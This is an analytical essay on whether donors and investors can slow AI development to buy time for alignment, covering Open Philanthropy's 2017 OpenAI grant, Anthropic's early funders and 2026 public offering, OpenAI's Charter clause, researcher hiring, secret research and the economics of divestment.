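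## Can funding, or refusing to fund, one project buy time?

Executives and officials decided on nearly all the slowdowns of 2026. Donors and investors can't order a developer to stop, but they can decide what to pay for. Their money could buy time in several ways:

- helping a careful developer take the lead
- hiring researchers away from work on AI capabilities
- paying for alignment research that stays secret, so that it doesn't help anyone build AGI sooner
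- buying influence over a developer that is already near the front
- refusing to invest in a careless developer

### What changes once other funders respond

An investor who puts $100 million into a developer adds much less than that if others would have supplied most of it. If the investment is *M* and others would have provided a share *c* of it, the developer ends up with *M* × (1 − *c*) more than it would otherwise have had. The same formula gives the developer's loss when an investor refuses, with *c* as the share that others provide instead.

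The effect also depends on how the developer spends the extra money. In a hypothetical case, others would have supplied 90 percent of the $100 million anyway, and the developer spends 5 percent of its budget on alignment. The investment then adds $10 million to the budget, with $0.5 million going to alignment and $9.5 million to everything else. If the investor instead gave the $100 million to independent alignment researchers, and other donors would have supplied only a fifth of it, funding for alignment work would rise by $80 million.

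An investment may make a profit, which the investor can then donate to alignment work. A respected funder's support can also attract other funders, in which case *c* is negative and the developer gains more than the funder gave.

### A board seat at OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, tried to buy influence over OpenAI with a grant of $10 million a year for three years (*OpenAI — General Support*, 2017). Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director.

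OpenAI was then a nonprofit that mostly worked on making AI more capable. It had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing the partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

The funder said the case depended more on this partnership than on the money. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It was also glad that OpenAI had other sources of money, because it didn't want to be the only funder OpenAI had to answer to.

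Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, objected that if the money was unimportant to OpenAI, then OpenAI must instead have been getting an endorsement as a safety project. He calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. That October, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what it granted OpenAI (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*).

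The money was probably not decisive. OpenAI's founders had announced pledges of $1 billion in 2015, and Microsoft invested another $1 billion in 2019. But pledges can be slow to arrive, and OpenAI spent only about $30 million in 2017, so the whole grant would cover roughly a year of its work at that rate. The grant therefore shortened the time available for alignment by at most about a year, and by much less if other donors would have filled the gap.

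It is harder to say what the board seat achieved, because a director's influence consists largely of private conversations. People who knew the board say that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. He left the board in 2021, the year that Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. By then he was married to Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy had disclosed their engagement in 2017, and also that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher and one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. These ties probably helped Karnofsky get a hearing at OpenAI, but also made it harder for Open Philanthropy to judge the company independently.

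The clearest test of board influence came in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. One of the directors was Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had the legal power they needed, but the staff could have rebuilt the project elsewhere with Microsoft's money. A board seat gives little power to slow a project if its staff and funding can leave together.

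Critics of the grant say it gave a reputation for caring about safety to a company that later sped up the whole field. Karnofsky has agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but he doesn't accept that OpenAI has been bad for the world overall, and in 2023 he counted the grant among Open Philanthropy's better ones. Both sides can be right about the facts, since the grant may have led to a few years of useful conversations without affecting what OpenAI did after 2021.

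### Anthropic's first investors

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long given money to AI safety, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in May 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round, which raised $580 million in April 2022, about $500 million of it from his cryptocurrency business, FTX. Both men said they were worried about dangerous AI, and Anthropic presented itself as a company that would study the safety of large models.

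This early money was hard to replace because few ordinary investors in 2021 would have put hundreds of millions of dollars into a research company without a product. If Tallinn and FTX had stayed away, Anthropic might have started a year or two later or remained much smaller. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, investors quickly became more willing to fund such companies. FTX had collapsed by then, but Google invested about $300 million in Anthropic within months, and Amazon promised up to $4 billion in September 2023, so no single backer was essential from 2023 on.

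An early investor has the most effect when it is hardest to know what the company will become. Some of Anthropic's first supporters understood that it would stay close to the frontier of AI without pushing it forward. But by 2023, Anthropic was telling potential investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

Tallinn had hoped to replace investors who didn't care about safety, which means choosing deals where *c* is close to 1. The developer then has a more careful shareholder but no more money than it would have had anyway. He told Semafor in 2023 that he thought the approach had failed. A shareholder with a small stake has few ways to make a company careful, and if *c* is lower than expected, the investment speeds the company up.

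The sums are now far larger. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reported that Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, raising about $81 billion. Anthropic (2026) later announced that its banks had also used an option to buy 147 million more shares, and that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies had bought $26 billion of shares privately.

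| Money | Amount | Compared with the OpenAI grant |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy to MIRI, 2017 | $3.75 million | 1/8 |
| Open Philanthropy to OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million | 1 |
| Anthropic's first round, 2021 | $124 million | 4 times |
| Anthropic's second round, 2022 | $580 million | 19 times |
| Anthropic's public offering, 2026 | $81 billion | 2,700 times |
| The same, with the extra shares and private sale | $119.5 billion | 4,000 times |

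Anthropic has also signed deals to spend $900 billion on computing in the coming years, $70 billion of it within 12 months. At the 12-month rate, $30 million would cover less than four hours of spending. No donor can now put a careful developer in the lead by adding money, or buy a board seat at the 2017 price.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. This promise would make it far more valuable to have a careful developer in the lead. The details are to be settled case by case, but the Charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

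In the invented case where A, B and C would finish in months 24, 27 and 33, a careful A could wait until month 33 instead of month 27 if B kept this kind of promise. That would give alignment work six more months and the help of B's researchers. Even a 5 percent chance that B would keep its word would add about nine days on average, more than a two-week stop at one of the three leading developers would gain.

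But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is close enough to AGI and careful enough to deserve help, and no outsider can force it to act. The clause also applies only if the rival is going to be first. Anthropic and OpenAI have been roughly level this autumn, so OpenAI can reasonably say the condition doesn't hold. It could keep saying so until very late, because two companies a few months apart may both believe they are ahead.

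Investment has also made the promise harder to keep. In 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shareholders. Its investors have since supplied tens of billions of dollars in the hope of a return, and they would lose much of it if OpenAI stopped competing. OpenAI has kept competing with Anthropic for customers, staff and capital. A funder who backs a careful developer today shouldn't count on the clause. It could become useful again if OpenAI agreed to let an independent body decide when its condition had been met.

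### Hiring researchers away

A donor could also offer capability researchers a good salary to work on alignment. The company they leave will usually replace them, so it loses only the difference between them and their replacements, plus the time it takes to hire and train someone new.

Suppose a donor hires ten of the 1,000 researchers at a leading company to work on alignment for a year, at $2 million each. If the company replaces nobody and all its researchers are equally productive, it falls behind by 3.7 days. If it had a one in three chance of being first, the first arrival is delayed by an average of 1.2 days, which gives a field of 600 alignment researchers two more person-years of work. The ten recruits add another ten person-years if they are as productive as existing alignment researchers, and five if they are half as productive. Either way, most of the benefit from the $20 million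 comes from the recruits' research rather than the delay.

The numbers improve if a few people matter far more than the rest, but those people are expensive. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million. If a donor has to outbid Meta, a sum the size of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant might not cover even one person.

It is also unclear whether the best people would be productive on alignment just because somebody paid them. In the 2021 chat that MIRI published, Yudkowsky said that researchers like projects they know will succeed and lead to a paper, which in his view rules out real research from the start. He named Paul Christiano as one of the few people trying to have fundamental ideas about alignment. He thought Christiano's ideas were all wrong, but that with ten more people like him "something might go right". Funders can attract applicants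 more easily than they can identify ten such people.

### Paying for secret research

A donor could also fund the kind of private research team that Yudkowsky wanted in 2021. He thought that if researchers were lucky enough to find a breakthrough in alignment, they would need such a team to use it, so he wanted to build one in advance.

Yudkowsky thought none of the existing organisations quite fitted. He would have liked to work with five particular people at Anthropic, isolated from everyone else there, but it seemed to him that he couldn't have them without the rest of the company. He wasn't sure Anthropic had time for him, or any interest in methods other than making the same kind of network bigger. Redwood Research, a new alignment organisation, was a possibility, though it hadn't yet shown that it could build anything like GPT-3. He also imagined a group at DeepMind that reported only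 to the chief executive, Demis Hassabis. One participant asked whether theft of code and data would be the main obstacle. Yudkowsky worried that anyone with a system administrator's access could copy everything.

Secret research saves time only compared with doing the same research openly, when rivals might use the results to build AGI sooner. It doesn't slow any developer down. A donor therefore has to consider whether the team would otherwise have published something useful to capability researchers, and whether the time saved outweighs the lost criticism and collaboration.

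MIRI's experience is discouraging. From 2018 it kept most of its new research private by default, with help from donors including Open Philanthropy. At the end of 2020 it announced that the main research effort it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Outsiders couldn't learn much from that failure, because they had never seen the work. One disappointing project is little evidence about secrecy in general, since most attempts to solve alignment fail whether or not anyone publishes them.

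Alignment research is cheaper to attempt than it was in 2021. Back then, a group that wanted to study a model like GPT-3 had to train one or persuade a company to give it access. Now it can download an open-weight model and inspect its internals privately. $30 million would pay for more than 850 AI agents to work on alignment for a year, at the hourly cost of the agents in the study by Chen and colleagues and not counting the chips for training.

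A commercially funded project can work in secret and still be racing to build superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and the company had raised about $3 billion by the following spring without releasing a product. It has an unusually strong reason not to publish and little pressure to sell anything. But because it works in secret, its investors have to trust that it will be careful at the end, and its rivals have to guess how close it is.

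### Refusing to invest

When FTX's bankruptcy managers sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, the buyers replaced FTX as owners, and Anthropic neither gained nor lost money. Selling existing shares affects a company only indirectly, by lowering the price it can get for new ones or the value of the shares it uses to pay staff.

Refusing to buy a company's new shares could affect it directly, but only if too few other people want them. Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78. Demand was strong enough that it sold 155 million more at a higher price, raising about $17 billion more than the original plan's maximum. If an investor had turned down $30 million of those shares on principle, someone else would have bought them.

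Economists have studied whether many such refusals add up. Berk and van Binsbergen, in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), showed that the effect on a company's cost of capital, the return investors demand for funding it, depends on how many investors refuse, how much of the market the targeted companies make up, and how closely their shares move with everything else. A simple version of this kind of model gives the increase in the cost of capital as

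*P* × *V* × *w* × (1 − *ρ*²) × *q*/(1 − *q*).

Here *q* is the share of investors' wealth that avoids the company, *P* is the extra return that investors demand for holding shares in general, *V* is the variance of the company's returns divided by the market's, *w* is the company's share of the market, and *ρ* is the correlation between its returns and those of all other shares. The remaining investors have to hold more of the company than they would like, so they want to be paid for the extra risk. If other shares are close substitutes, *ρ* is near 1 and they want very little compensation.

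The table uses invented values for a company like Anthropic: *P* = 5 percent, *V* = 9, *w* = 2 percent and *ρ* = 0.5. The last column applies the increase to the $118 billion that Anthropic itself received in November.

| Investors who refuse | Increase in cost of capital | Extra return owed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.007 points | $8 million |
| 10% | 0.08 points | $88 million |
| 50% | 0.7 points | $0.8 billion |
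| 80% | 2.7 points | $3.2 billion |

If half of all investors refused, the extra $0.8 billion would be about 1.1 percent of Anthropic's computing bill for the next 12 months. If the company cut its computing by that much, and research speed grew with the square root of computing power, it would lose about two days of research a year. Berk and van Binsbergen similarly concluded that divestment at the levels they observed was too weak to change companies' real investment decisions.

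Some evidence points to larger effects. *The Price of Sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) found that shares in American tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies had returned around 3 percent a year more than comparable shares, as we would expect if many institutions avoided them and kept their prices low. *Sin Stocks Revisited* (Blitz and Fabozzi, 2017) replied that the difference disappears after accounting for how profitable these companies are and how little they invest. Even if the 3 percent figure is right, tobacco companies reached it only after pension funds and universities had avoided them for decades, and few people in AI expect to have that long.

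Raising a company's cost of capital can also increase the harm investors want to reduce. Hartzmark and Shue, in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2022), found that heavily polluting companies pollute more when funding becomes more expensive, because they keep using their existing dirty methods and put off cleaner ones that take years to pay for themselves. An AI developer short of money could likewise cut its alignment team or launch a product early. Investors who want to slow a careless developer would need to take away enough money to stop large training runs, not just enough to strain its budget.

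Withholding money works better against a private company that needs a huge sum from a few backers. OpenAI is an example, although its investors' doubts are commercial. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target. Its annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, and it had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the previous quarter.

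In the same few weeks, Anthropic raised several times what OpenAI was looking for. So the money stayed in AI development, and more of it went to OpenAI's closest rival. Someone who believes Anthropic is much more careful than OpenAI would see this as a far larger transfer from a careless developer to a careful one than any donor could arrange. But investors made it because Anthropic's products were selling better, and they could reverse it next year if OpenAI's sell better.

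### The statement before Anthropic's offering

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and published it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories included safety researchers such as Nate Soares and Geoffrey Irving, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

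Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the organisers' charges that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as one of its main advantages, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. In the statement, they accuse the company of using its reputation for safety "to court investors, employees, and the public", but they don't ask investors to refuse the shares.

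Anthropic's share price then moved sharply in both directions. *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers the first day, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (AiSeek, 2026) covers the next week and a half, and *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports where the price stood on 4 December.

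| Date | Share price | Compared with the $83 offer |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| Following week, lowest point | $73.85 | −11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| 4 December | About $120 | +45% |

Neither the low of $73.85 nor the rise afterwards shows whether the statement influenced investors in Anthropic. Anthropic set its offer price on the day the statement came out, when its banks must already have collected most of the orders. The market was also turbulent. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3 percent on the first day of trading, and Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, mentions the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive and the prospect of a Congress more hostile to data centres.

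The statement also told investors little they didn't know. Anthropic's prospectus had already warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If the statement had persuaded 1 percent of investors never to own the shares, the model above suggests that the cost of capital would have risen by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too little to detect in a share that gained 15.9 percent in a single day.

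The statement could still matter without affecting the price, for instance by making researchers less willing to join Anthropic or legislators less willing to trust it. But shareholders might do better to keep their shares and argue. *Exit versus Voice* (2022), by Broccardo, Zingales and the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, who signed the statement, models companies that harm outsiders. If most shareholders care even slightly about the harm, they can vote to stop it, whereas selling their shares stops it only if nearly everyone cares a lot. When most shareholders are selfish, selling works better than voting, though both are weak. Voting works only where outside shareholders can outvote the founders, and founders of technology companies often keep enough votes to prevent that.

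### Is a safety-minded developer just one more racer?

A new developer brings the arrival of the first advanced AI closer unless it slows the others down, so anyone who funds one needs to show that its caution is worth the lost time. Some people in AI safety think that OpenAI and then Anthropic each sped up AI development so much that no later safety work could make up for the lost time.

The release of ChatGPT offers some evidence that an AI project can help start a race even if it holds back its own product. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and didn't release it, partly to avoid setting off a race. But *The Atlantic* reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to release ChatGPT in November 2022 after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot.

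But Amodei's "race to the top" has had some success. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which made stronger safeguards a condition of training and releasing more dangerous models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within eight months. The nonprofit now called METR had developed much of the idea, but a nonprofit couldn't have shown that a company can adopt such a policy and still attract customers.

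Anthropic has since used its position in other ways. In April 2026 it held back its Mythos model, which had found more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026). In June it asked all developers, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their own successors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. Nearly half of the frontier developers' employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July worked at Anthropic. Fortune reports that Amodei asks new recruits to tell the rival companies they turned down why they did so, hoping those companies will improve.

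Each of these benefits has a weak point. A company can withhold a dangerous model only after building it, and without Anthropic, a model like Mythos might have arrived a few months later. Competitors that copy a good policy may also copy later changes that weaken it. In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone if necessary, which was the promise most useful for buying time. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports Anthropic's response that it still has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and a policy on when to slow down.

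Investors add pressure in the other direction. In September, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as struggling to balance safety against their need for new models to win over developers before going public. On 28 August, while still recovering from the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Anthropic now has shareholders who paid $83 or more a share and expect the company to grow.

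People also disagree about how much Anthropic's safety research is worth. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, leads attempts to work out what the numbers inside a neural network mean. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that Olah was exceptional for working on anything important at all, but would get "far too little done far too late". Someone more hopeful about alignment will credit Anthropic with training hundreds of people to work on it, with models that independent researchers couldn't have afforded to build.

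The case for funding another such developer is weaker now than it was in 2021. Several companies already publish safety frameworks and study their own models, so a newcomer would add less, and it would need tens of billions of dollars a year to keep up. It would also bring first arrival forward by less than Anthropic did, because more companies are already racing. A donor with $30 million can't create one alone, and would have to rely on ordinary investors to supply the rest and not to interfere when caution costs them money.
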